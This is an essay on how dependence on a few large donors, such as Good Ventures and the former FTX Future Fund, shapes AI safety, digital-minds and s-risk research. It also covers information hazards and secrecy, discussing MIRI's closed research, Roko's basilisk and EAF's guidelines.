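Habryka thought public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could make a grant less likely, and that grantees needed to know this when deciding how openly to speak. He presented this as his best guess and gave no example. Muehlhauser had written that Open Philanthropy funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy tolerated critics, but he doubted Good Ventures did. Moskovitz was later willing to give through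 Habryka's own platform, which is evidence that he doesn't punish critics as a general rule. That may not reassure a new institute with three employees, which has much more to lose if it offends him.

Grantmaking staff have a reason of their own to avoid ideas the donor dislikes. Suppose that investigating a grant takes 100 hours, and that the donor accepts 90 percent of ordinary recommendations but 30 percent of strange ones. Staff then spend about 111 hours for each ordinary grant approved and about 333 for each strange one. A sensible grantmaker would investigate a strange idea only if it seemed about three times as valuable as an ordinary one. Staff may therefore pass over strange ideas even if no one forbids them, and may sincerely report that there were few good strange proposals.

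The staff's judgement could change too. Habryka expected Open Philanthropy's estimates to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong views about reputation, because repeated disagreements with its main donor would strain the relationship. He recalled that until late 2023 staff had told him it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them thought much better than average. Muehlhauser denied that staff opinion had ever decided grants in this way. He wrote that even the AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and had never settled the matter by majority vote. Habryka and Muehlhauser disagree partly about how things worked before 2024, which outsiders can't settle because they have no record of rejected ideas.

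A dominant funder can hold a field back by having too few staff. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, conceded that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving over the previous year or two, although he had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. After an open call with a faster approval process, its giving in this area rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The funder was therefore responsible for at least some of the earlier shortfall. With several funders of similar size, one organisation's slow hiring would have mattered less.

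Other donors may also misread a refusal. Muehlhauser warned that a refusal doesn't reveal its reason, and that most guesses he had heard were wrong. But a small donor with no time to investigate may still take it as expert advice. Such a donor might think a project has a 50 percent chance of being good, and believe that the large funder refuses 40 percent of good projects and 80 percent of bad ones. After a refusal, the donor should lower that chance to 33 percent. If the funder refused because it avoids the whole subject, however, the refusal is not evidence about the project, and the chance should stay at 50 percent. A funder that doesn't say which subjects it avoids will lead other donors to underrate projects on those subjects.

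One participant in the 2024 discussion similarly argued that the main funder should be open about which subjects it excludes. Someone who knows that it won't support a subject could, for example, take a well-paid job and donate to that subject instead of trying to work on it. Moskovitz's concern that such openness would lead to endless arguments over boundaries is legitimate, but a short list of excluded subjects would give critics less to argue about than reasons for individual decisions would.

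Coefficient Giving has suggested that good work falls outside Good Ventures' limits. Lewars quotes its estimate that the grants it can recommend to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The gap is large, but the organisation was trying to recruit those donors. The gap may also have causes other than embarrassment, since some grantees need money quickly and others can't accept Good Ventures' money without seeming partisan or foreign. Muehlhauser added that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI donors he advised, so replacing it with a typical donor could make unconventional work harder to fund. He hoped the field would eventually have several donors of that size.

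### The loss of the second large donor

For most of 2022, the field had another very large donor. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX launched the Future Fund that February, planning to give at least $100 million within a year to projects meant to improve the long-run future, including AI safety. They also gave outside people budgets for recommending grants using their own judgement.

Customers began withdrawing their money from FTX in early November 2022, and the exchange could not repay them. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November because they could no longer make grants, and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some applicants had already made plans around promised grants, and groups that had been paid had to consider whether the bankrupt company's creditors would demand the money back.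 More people now needed help from Open Philanthropy, the remaining large donor, but it paused most new commitments to work on the long-run future while it reconsidered how good a grant needed to be.

Lewars remembers the collapse as incredibly damaging, even though FTX's foundation provided a relatively small share of the wider movement's money. It also damaged the reputation of donors and grantees who had no part in the fraud, and critics were still listing Bankman-Fried beside Moskovitz and Tallinn in 2025. Groups had to look for new donors when their association with effective altruism had become harder to explain.

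Adding donors protects a field's income better than its reputation. Suppose each large donor has a 2 percent chance of a serious scandal in a given year. A field with one donor has a 2 percent chance of losing all its money. With five equal donors, it has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one scandal, but would usually lose only a fifth of its money. If the public blames the whole field for any donor's scandal, its reputation is in more danger with five donors than with one.

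The Future Fund's outside recommenders offered no protection, because all their budgets came from the same fortune. At least five new grantmaking bodies started in 2023, but none had nearly as much money as Good Ventures, and when Good Ventures left several areas in 2024, there was no comparable donor to replace it.

### What more funders would change

A strange but good project benefits from having several places to apply. Suppose each funder has a 20 percent chance of backing it, and each decides independently. The project fails only if every funder says no, so if *p* is the chance that one funder backs it and *n* is the number of funders, the chance that at least one does is

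1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each funder has a 20 percent chance of backing a worthwhile project, having five funders who decide independently raises its chance of being funded to 67 percent. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 23 percent.

| Funders | Chance that a good project is backed | Chance that a harmful project is backed |
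|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 5, when two must agree | 26% | 2% |

The higher risk from harmful projects is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the curse, model several well-meaning actors who each estimate the value of an action, with some error, and go ahead if their estimate is positive. The more actors there are, the more likely one of them is to make an error large enough that a bad action looks good. The one who acts is therefore often the one who has made the biggest mistake. A funder who backs a project that every informed colleague has declined should at least ask whether those colleagues noticed a problem the funder missed.

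The best number of funders depends on how common and how damaging harmful projects are. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, and a harmful one does as much damage as a good one does good, each extra funder up to the ninth adds more expected benefit than harm, and the tenth adds more harm than benefit. If harmful projects do twice as much damage, the limit is five. Lewars favours a handful of large, professional funders, and he expects the new AI fortunes to produce fewer than fifteen of comparable size. The limits of nine and five roughly support his preference for a handful, but they are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the probabilities behind them.

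A single funder is still subject to the curse, since it backs 5 percent of harmful projects in this example and has no equal to point out a mistake. If two of five independent funders had to agree, 26 percent of good projects would be funded instead of 20 percent, and harmful ones would be funded less than half as often. Requiring a second funder is a crude version of the principle of conformity that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued for, under which people who could act alone give weight to what the rest of the group thinks.

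Requiring more than one funder to agree would make it harder for strange projects to get funded. With five potential funders, such a project would have a 67 percent chance of funding if only one had to agree. The requirement makes more sense for a national campaign for AI rights, which might turn legislators against the whole subject, than for a philosopher's paper on machine consciousness.

#### When funders think alike

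The figures in the table assume that each funder decides independently. Real funders hire from the same small community, read the same reports and ask each other for advice, so their decisions are correlated. If all five always agree, the chances are the same as with one funder, 20 percent for the good project and 5 percent for the harmful one. If they all agree half the time and decide independently the other half, the chances are halfway between those for one and five funders, or about 44 and 14 percent.

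Correlation between funders' judgments therefore makes the field less likely to support harmful projects, but also less likely to support good, strange ones. These effects need not be equal. Funders might share a fear of embarrassment but disagree about which projects are dangerous. They would then all refuse research on digital minds, while a reckless but respectable project could still find a funder. It would be better for funders to share evidence about possible harm but decide independently what is worth studying.

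Splitting Coefficient Giving into two organisations might achieve little. Lewars concedes that new foundations may hire people with the same views, or recruit experienced grantmakers from existing foundations. He suggests looking outside effective altruism, for instance among the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. They would bring different judgement on global health, though few would have a reason to know about s-risks.

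### Ways to reduce the dependence

#### Endowments and longer grants

Endowments offer the strongest protection against a donor's change of mind, because the donor gives up the money for good. Habryka had wanted an independent grantmaker to have one. But an endowment that pays out 5 percent a year needs $40 million to provide $2 million annually, the most that Longview typically offered for a single digital minds project in 2026. A donor who expects AI to change the world within ten years may reasonably prefer to spend the $40 million now.

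An endowment also gives lasting power to whoever runs it. Trustees may have narrower tastes than the donor they replaced, and grantees can't count on them losing interest. Grants that last several years provide some of the same security for less money. BlueDot, for example, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 as general support for three years. If the donor withdraws, a grantee with such a grant has time to look for others, as long as the donor has already paid or can still pay. After FTX collapsed, some of the grants it had promised went unpaid.

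#### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to several people who can each make grants without asking permission. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four such people gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant. This shows that small independent grants can lead to something the dominant funder later values highly. But Manifund was raising money for the programme and chose to describe successes, so the example is weak evidence of how the average grant turns out.

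Regrantors can also support groups that larger funders avoid. Four of them gave Lightcone a total of $135,000 through Manifund, and one explained that Lightcone had "a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects". These grants help, but they are small compared with what a large donor can provide. Manifund gave about $6 million in 2025, or 1 percent of the listed total.

Demand for such grants far exceeds supply. In 2026 a related programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 projects. Small grantmakers can also close. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, businesses and work close to policy, which cautious institutions find awkward. A smaller successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one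 full-time employee.

Regranting increases the number of people choosing grants, but not necessarily the number of donors. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving put BlueDot in charge of its grants for people changing careers and provided the money for them. BlueDot may choose different people, but it still depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. If the original donor withdraws, all of its regrantors can lose their budgets at once.

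#### More donors for one grantmaker

Coefficient Giving has been recruiting other donors, and the team that works with them grew from two people to ten in 2025. Each new donor makes Coefficient Giving's staff less dependent on Good Ventures. If donors decide separately, staff who can't interest one in digital minds can try another.

A larger group of donors can also make a grantmaker more timid. Berger expected "a natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution as the organisation worked with more donors, and wanted to keep making occasional bets that seem weird. If ten donors pooled their money, each objected to a random 10 percent of strange grants, and the grantmaker avoided any grant that one of them opposed, only about 35 percent of the strange grants would survive. Having ten donors would be an advantage if each could decline to fund a grant without preventing the others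 from funding it.

New donors don't add new judgement if they follow the existing grantmaker. Lewars gives the example of Warren Buffett, who pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation in 2006. Many people admired him for putting results before his ego, and the decision avoided the cost of building another foundation. But Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have made global health less dependent on one organisation. Buffett has since excluded the Gates Foundation from his legacy. A large new AI donor faces the same choice. Following Coefficient Giving would probably lead to better grants in the first few years, but building an alternative might do more for projects that Coefficient Giving's staff or donors don't like.

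#### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons let donors share advice and costs without having to agree. In the second half of 2023, SFF used its S-process, or Simulation Process, to advise Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Six recommenders each stated how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant at every level of funding. This value normally falls as a project gets more money, since a first salary matters more than a fifth. An algorithm then cycled through the recommenders, each time giving that person's next dollars to the project where they valued them most. Donors could simulate the results of giving some recommenders more money to allocate than others.

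Taking turns helps projects that divide opinion. If one recommender thinks a study of s-risks is the best proposal and the rest think it worthless, the study can still receive money on that person's turns. A committee that averaged everyone's scores would probably choose a proposal that everyone considered merely acceptable.

Lightcone Commons uses a similar system and aims to let more donors take part. When two donors want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a donor with $10 million will pay up to $100,000 for a project, and a donor with $5 million will pay up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays about $66,700 and the smaller one $33,300. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Splitting the cost gives donors less reason to wait for someone else to pay and avoids the waste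 of two funders each covering the whole budget.

According to *Lightcone Commons*, donors and evaluators have no way to block each other's grants. One reluctant donor therefore can't stop everyone else, but the unilateralist's curse returns. Sharing information provides some protection, because donors can read almost all the evaluations and watch evaluators debate before they commit. Anyone who changes their allocation at the end gives the others a chance to respond. By design, a donor can still ignore every warning and go ahead.

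The organisers have some power to refuse grants. Lightcone reserves the right not to send a grant through its non-profit or company, though a donor can pay the grantee directly. In SFF's 2026 round, the organisers did not arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended, and their chief executive acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFF also withdrew one published recommendation after learning that the researcher had made public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It has since invited nine outside organisations to comment on disputed grants, but their advice isn't binding. Funders evidently still worry about associations when a field has more than one donor.

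Evaluators also have little time to understand unfamiliar subjects. SFF expected its 2026 recommenders to spend about 30 hours on a round, and one recommender counted more than 200 applications, which allows about nine minutes each. That recommender spent much longer than 30 hours and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by letting evaluators concentrate on subjects they know. A proposal on digital minds would benefit if one evaluator knew the subject well, but might get no attention if none did. Many of the 15 evaluators confirmed by November came from the community around LessWrong, so they may make similar mistakes even though they vote separately.

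In July 2026 the organisers forecast that the first round would raise $15–25 million, but by November they expected about $45 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others gave the same amount, so each side had some assurance that it wouldn't be giving alone. But donors can leave between rounds, and the platform can't promise a grantee money for the following year.

#### Donors whose fortunes move together

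New donors may not protect the field if their money comes from the same source. Lewars puts the potential windfall from AI fortunes at more than $37 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of giving depended on two companies' stock market listings. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Until recently the field had attracted few new large donors. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time.

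Existing donors are exposed to AI companies too. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic was likely to be worth billions. Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on AI. Chen asked several people how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose around 80 percent of their value within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Such a crash could shrink several donors' budgets at once, even if they make their decisions independently.

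Owning shares in AI companies also gives donors a financial stake in what researchers find. If AI systems turned out to have morally important interests, companies might have to limit how they train or use them, which could reduce profits. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures announced in October 2026 that when they invest in AI companies as part of their grantmaking, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial stake in the policies they fund. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Digital minds researchers would find that harder, because people who work at AI companies are among the few potential donors who already take the subject seriously.

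## Information hazards and the cost of secrecy

Having more donors helps a cause only if researchers can tell them what they have found. Some researchers withhold findings they think could do harm. They may be right, but their caution can leave the cause without a convincing public argument, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a finding is kept secret because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

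### Dangerous, distressing and embarrassing information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper names many such dangers but gives no reason to think that any particular one is large. It does not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

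Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard bear directly on unconventional AI causes. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because a capable person could work out the rest. Learning that something is possible can also encourage people to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when discussion points people towards a harmful possibility that they could already have read about. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a public debate about the worst vulnerabilities shortens the search. A psychological reaction hazard arises when information hurts the person who learns it. Bostrom's example is a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war, and who will die in peace if the letter with the news arrives too late for her to read it.

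Bostrom also listed embarrassment hazards, in which the disclosure of embarrassing facts about people causes them distress or loss of standing. By that definition, a foundation's private email about avoiding bad press is an information hazard. But unlike a dangerous idea, which can hurt anyone, an embarrassing fact mainly hurts the people keeping it secret, and the public may benefit from learning what embarrasses a foundation.

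The term "information hazard" can easily be applied too broadly. Someone who shares Moskovitz's worry about *Terminator* comparisons might argue that bad publicity for a paper on conscious software makes a catastrophe more likely, because legislators may stop listening to AI safety researchers. One way to distinguish information hazards from reputational risks is to ask whether the information would still do harm if nobody knew who had written it. Anonymity prevents most embarrassment but doesn't make a dangerous idea safer. The test isn't perfect, since an anonymous paper can still embarrass a whole field.

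Bostrom thought that fear for one's reputation could itself do harm. Some subjects attract crackpots, so serious academics avoid them or study them with needless formalism that crackpots would struggle to imitate. He warned that important research may not get done because the best researchers and their sponsors are protecting their reputations. Research on digital minds and s-risks fits this description well.

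### How caution starves a cause

A researcher might work out a plausible way for a conflict between AI systems to cause astronomical suffering. The scenario would be the best evidence that the problem deserves funding, but publishing it might inspire someone to bring it about. If the researcher therefore publishes only the general claim that such conflicts could go very badly, readers will reasonably find it vague.

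When a researcher keeps a scenario secret, nobody outside a small circle can check it. A computer scientist might have noticed that it requires something AI systems can't do, or an economist might have explained why both sides would prefer to settle. Without their criticism, the researcher could spend years on a mistake. Even a researcher who is right has no published work to convince an employer or a funder.

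A funder who can't have a proposal reviewed must rely on trust. Suppose one in five proposals is as good as its author believes, and that reviewers who read a full proposal approve 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the rest. Their approval raises the chance that a proposal is good from 20 to 50 percent. If the proposal is secret, the chance stays at 20 percent unless the funder has some other reason to believe the researcher. Funders will therefore tend to support people they already know, which makes it hard for newcomers to start.

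Students rarely hear about a subject that nobody writes about, and those who find it may not know who else is interested. Harris found that even early writers on AI rights, who published their work, often overlooked one another.

Secrecy also leaves critics unanswered. If someone calls s-risks idle speculation, a researcher who replies that there is a good answer but it's too dangerous to share will sound evasive. Undecided donors hear a clear objection and no reply. The field then attracts less money and fewer people, which leaves fewer experts to judge whether the secret was worth keeping.

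### MIRI's closed research

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Its *2018 Update* (2018) explained that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI was looking for clearer concepts for thinking about powerful AI, and feared that these might help people build such systems as well as control them. It thought it should share its insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and so makes the result more trustworthy without speeding it up. They might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. MIRI did not know which kind of insight it would produce, and thought that finding out could take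 years.

MIRI chose secrecy partly because publishing could be dangerous, but also because it wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas, which it thought few outsiders found useful. Its researchers also noticed that they avoided thoughts that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. Other groups may behave similarly. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts discouraged dissent and seemed to make the debate worse.

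MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and considered this a real drawback. But readers had repeatedly misunderstood its papers, so it concluded that most weren't gaining much from them.

Two years later Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the non-public project that had most excited him had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some of the staff involved were leaving. A year earlier MIRI had described its progress as steady, although it was disappointed with the concrete results. Outsiders had little evidence to judge either statement by.

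Secrecy may not have caused the failure. Ambitious research often fails, and Soares did not mention the policy as a possible cause. But outside critics could have helped decide among his three explanations. Other researchers can't learn much from a failure they haven't seen, and may try the same approach.

MIRI's secrecy policy did not cut off its funding. After the policy began, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750 for general support, an amount set by combining the judgements of a committee. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. This is strong evidence that secrecy does not always deter funders. But MIRI had published research for years before adopting the policy, and a new institute has no such record. MIRI also depended heavily on keeping Open Philanthropy's trust,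 since about two-thirds of its support in 2020 came through that one grantmaker.

In 2018 MIRI left outreach mostly to others. By 2023 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It now thought technical research very unlikely to succeed in time, and the release of ChatGPT had made officials and the public more willing to discuss human extinction. One of its new aims was to speak openly about important considerations where that could make them more normal to discuss. This was compatible with its earlier caution about technical results, because it could warn people about a danger without publishing a method that might increase it.

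### The post that became famous

The best-known example of suppression going wrong happened on LessWrong. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future AI that might punish people who had imagined it but not helped create it. The argument rests on very doubtful assumptions about how such an AI would reason, but it distressed some readers. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, reacted angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years.

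The ban made the post famous. Bloggers and journalists spread the idea under the name "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature whose glance kills, and many people heard of it only because Yudkowsky had tried to remove it. His alarm also led readers to assume that he found the argument convincing. He later said that he never had, and that he had objected to someone publishing an idea they believed would hurt its readers. He regretted not making this clearer.

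The following year, Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because people who notice them may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Such examples overstate how often suppression fails, since people rarely hear about the successes. But a public ban seems especially risky when people have already read the material, and a quiet request to the basilisk's author might have attracted much less notice. The basilisk has probably also made it harder to discuss suffering caused by AI without reminding people of an internet joke.

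### The s-risk guidelines

People who write about s-risks worry that their work could distress readers, and that a reader who becomes convinced the future will be terrible might turn to violence.

In March 2019 Vollmer, Torges and colleagues wrote *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. They were concerned about people who believe three things together: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should act on their own calculations even against ordinary morality, and that they should take ideas literally. They knew of no specific case of violence, and thought any attempt at it would be wrong and would probably increase suffering rather than reduce it.

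They encouraged authors to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks rather than how bad the future could be overall. They advised those who still discussed the larger question to include some of the best arguments against pessimism, even beyond what academic norms require, and to put graphic descriptions of suffering in context. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly papers, and it told authors to choose honesty when it conflicted with cooperation.

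Vollmer and colleagues gave this advice partly for safety, but they also expected it to protect the reputation of people who worked on reducing suffering and help them attract talent and funding. Because concerns about danger and image can lead to the same recommendations, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to this advice.

In a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked the other side, people who wrote about human extinction, to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future full of suffering. He also suggested that they mention ways to prevent such outcomes, but not cite work that didn't deserve it. The document was not meant for publication. Open Philanthropy, MIRI, 80,000 Hours, Bostrom and MacAskill endorsed it.

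Nick Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, and his guidelines are dated 3 July 2019. Good Ventures lists a two-year, $1 million grant to EAF in the same month, and Open Philanthropy names Beckstead as one of the grant's two investigators. Spread evenly, the grant would have provided $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant's web page that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work, because speculative research focused on suffering could be counterproductive unless it was "communicated about carefully". A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise goals that people with different values share.

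#### Knutsson's criticism

That October, Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student at Stockholm University who had worked for EAF's research institute, published a long criticism of what he saw as an attempt to use money to influence moral philosophy (Knutsson, 2019). He wrote that EAF had shown him both documents on 18 July and essentially told him that he could probably get funding if he followed its guidelines. He gathered from a conversation with a manager at EAF that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without them.

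Knutsson also described pressure on particular pieces of writing. A journal had accepted his paper arguing against moral views of the kind he thought Beckstead held, and Stefan Torges, a co-director of EAF, asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson then asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines. It replied that it had nothing to add to the grant's web page, and EAF also declined to answer his questions.

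Knutsson did not believe fear of violence was the whole explanation. Several of the philosophers who endorsed Beckstead's document had promoted utilitarian or similar views, which critics also accuse of justifying killing if the results are good enough. He suspected they wanted to spread their own ethical views and suppress competing ones.

EAF described a fairer exchange. In a message that Knutsson quotes, Torges wrote that EAF would do less to promote pessimism about the future and s-risks, but that more widely read authors would take its concerns into account in return. EAF had already commented on material from 80,000 Hours and a forthcoming book by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, EAF said it had developed the guidelines with Beckstead and expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, giving Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.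 It published the guidelines and admitted that it should have done so sooner and should have asked for feedback more systematically.

One commenter on that announcement argued that the exchange still looked lopsided. People worried about extinction only had to mention bad futures, which they should care about anyway, while people focused on suffering had to present arguments against their own moral views. EAF replied that balanced writing would persuade more people and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter then accepted that the arrangement might be fair.

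The documents support part of Knutsson's case. The funder openly wanted EAF to communicate differently, one of its staff helped to develop the guidelines and investigated the grant, and EAF associated the guidelines with funding. The documents do not show that Open Philanthropy made the money conditional on the guidelines or intended to silence anyone. Knutsson said he lacked conclusive evidence for some of his concerns, and he chose not to question everyone he criticised before publishing. But he no longer had access to the July version of EAF's guidelines and thought the September text might be milder, so the surviving text may understate what EAF first asked of authors.

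Keeping the guidelines private made an innocent explanation harder to believe. EAF later published them, so it evidently didn't consider the advice too dangerous to share. If it had published them in March, readers could have judged whether the advice was reasonable and known that some authors might be following it. That would have removed Knutsson's complaint about secrecy, though not his complaint about the moral content.

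### Whether secrecy works

Caution is easiest to justify when an idea could help someone make a threat. In its plans for 2020, EAF wrote that threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. A detailed account of such threats could make them more likely, and retracting it wouldn't make readers forget it.

Secrecy is less useful if other people are about to have the same idea. Suppose each of 20 researchers independently has a 5 percent chance of having it each year. The chance that at least one does so is 64 percent within a year and 95 percent within three. With only two researchers, it is about 10 percent in the first year. Secrets therefore tend to last longest in very small fields, where secrecy also leaves the fewest people to find mistakes. Whoever has the idea next may publish it without hesitation, which is another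 form of the unilateralist's curse. A delay can still be useful if someone uses it to prepare a defence.

People may also overestimate the importance of the secrets they keep. Bostrom quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings higher status. Someone whose status depends on knowing a dangerous idea has little reason to ask whether it's wrong. Bostrom thought outsiders often had good reason to be sceptical of insiders who wanted to avoid scrutiny, but he also thought some future discoveries could be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

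Most of the case for funding s-risk research doesn't require dangerous details. EAF publicly compared threats between AI systems to the Cold War, and published a research agenda on how such systems might make credible commitments or bargain peacefully. A donor can see from these why the problem might matter. Details become necessary when a donor asks how likely a particular scenario is, and by then they are usually interested enough for a private conversation.

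### Between silence and publication

EAF also shared research privately. Vollmer and colleagues suggested circulating sensitive writing among researchers while keeping it off the public internet, which they said had raised awareness of s-risks. In 2019 EAF gave workshop participants nine internal articles and working papers. The 21 AI safety and strategy researchers at one workshop, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI, rated its content 4.3 out of 5.

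Those researchers could check some of the work, so private circulation avoids part of the harm of secrecy. It helps newcomers less, because they have to know someone to be invited. EAF admitted that it produced less written research in 2019 than it had planned. Its grant fund also ended the year with about $600,000 unspent, partly because it had failed to hire an analyst, so a shortage of people as well as money was limiting its work.

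Review before publication can help when an author doesn't know whether a paper is dangerous. Suppose it would do 10 units of good if harmless and 50 units of damage if dangerous, and the chance of danger is 20 percent. Publishing at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

Permanent secrecy, worth zero, therefore looks better. But if a year of review reliably identifies danger and reduces the benefit by 2 units, to 8, waiting is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4. If reviewers missed the danger half the time but never blocked a harmless paper, waiting would still be worth 1.4.

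The choice of reviewer matters because anyone can confuse a dangerous paper with an embarrassing one. EAF sensibly suggested that authors seek comments from people with different views, but it also offered comments from its own staff, who had a stake in the field's reputation and funding. A better arrangement would include a reviewer with no connection to the author's funder, and would ask reviewers to judge separately whether a paper could help someone do harm and whether it would look bad. If the only concern is that it would look bad, the author should be free to ignore that concern.

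Sharing a sensitive proposal with funders lets them judge the evidence and consult an expert in confidence. But each extra reader increases the chance of a leak, so the author may approach only a few funders and lose much of the benefit of having several places to apply. The funders who see the proposal gain more power over the project. A refusal is also harder to challenge because nobody else knows what they refused.

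Sometimes the best response to an information hazard is to publish as normal. Bostrom thought this was true in many cases, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. Where partial information misleads people, he recommended giving them more information. If the harm comes from how the information is presented, authors can present it differently. For example, a philosopher can discuss whether an AI system might suffer without describing the suffering vividly.

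Research organizations can also set an expiry date on secrets. Under MIRI's policy, someone had to find a reason to publish each result, so a harmless one could stay hidden because nobody had time to review it. If researchers instead had to justify keeping each result secret every two years, harmless work would tend to come out even when they were busy, though something dangerous might also come out through neglect. They could reduce that risk by publishing only the question at first, which would still tell other researchers that somebody had worked on it and whom to ask.

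## The problem of being too early

Some researchers do the work and then withhold a dangerous result. More often, funders postpone the work because they think it is too early to start. That can be a good reason to wait, or a polite way to refuse an embarrassing subject.

### Three meanings of "too early"

A funder who calls a cause premature may mean that researchers can't do the work well yet, because they lack a method or because the systems they want to study don't exist. The funder can check this by asking what researchers would do with the money this year, and whether results from a few years ago are still useful. Technical AI safety was once partly in this position. Berger wrote in his annual letter for Coefficient Giving that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments easier. By then the field had enough useful lines of research but was short of money and people.

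Other funders say "too early" to mean that the public or the relevant experts aren't ready to hear about the subject. Evidence for this comes from surveys, market research and conversations with the people whose help the field will need. MIRI, for example, left outreach mostly to others until ChatGPT made officials more willing to discuss human extinction. It makes sense to delay a campaign when its audience isn't ready, but that is a poor reason to delay a study that few people will read.

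A donor may also believe that the same money would do more good later. To test that belief, the donor has to compare the likely return on investments with the value of starting now, and guess how many other donors will be giving by then. AI fortunes have grown quickly, which favours waiting. But if many donors sell their shares to donate in the same few years, the best projects may already have plenty of money, so each extra dollar may achieve less.

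A researcher who hears only that a proposal is premature can't tell whether to improve the method or look for a more patient donor. The philosophers who wrote about AI rights in the 1980s could do their work but had hardly any audience. Someone who wanted to test AI systems for signs of experience then would have had no systems worth testing.

### When early work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the value of early and late work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. The main reason he gave for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might learn that they had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers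 would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that specific research could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much done early as done later.

Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. Training is worth more at the beginning of a career because people use their skills for longer. Recruits may recruit others, so Ord thought one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. But he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

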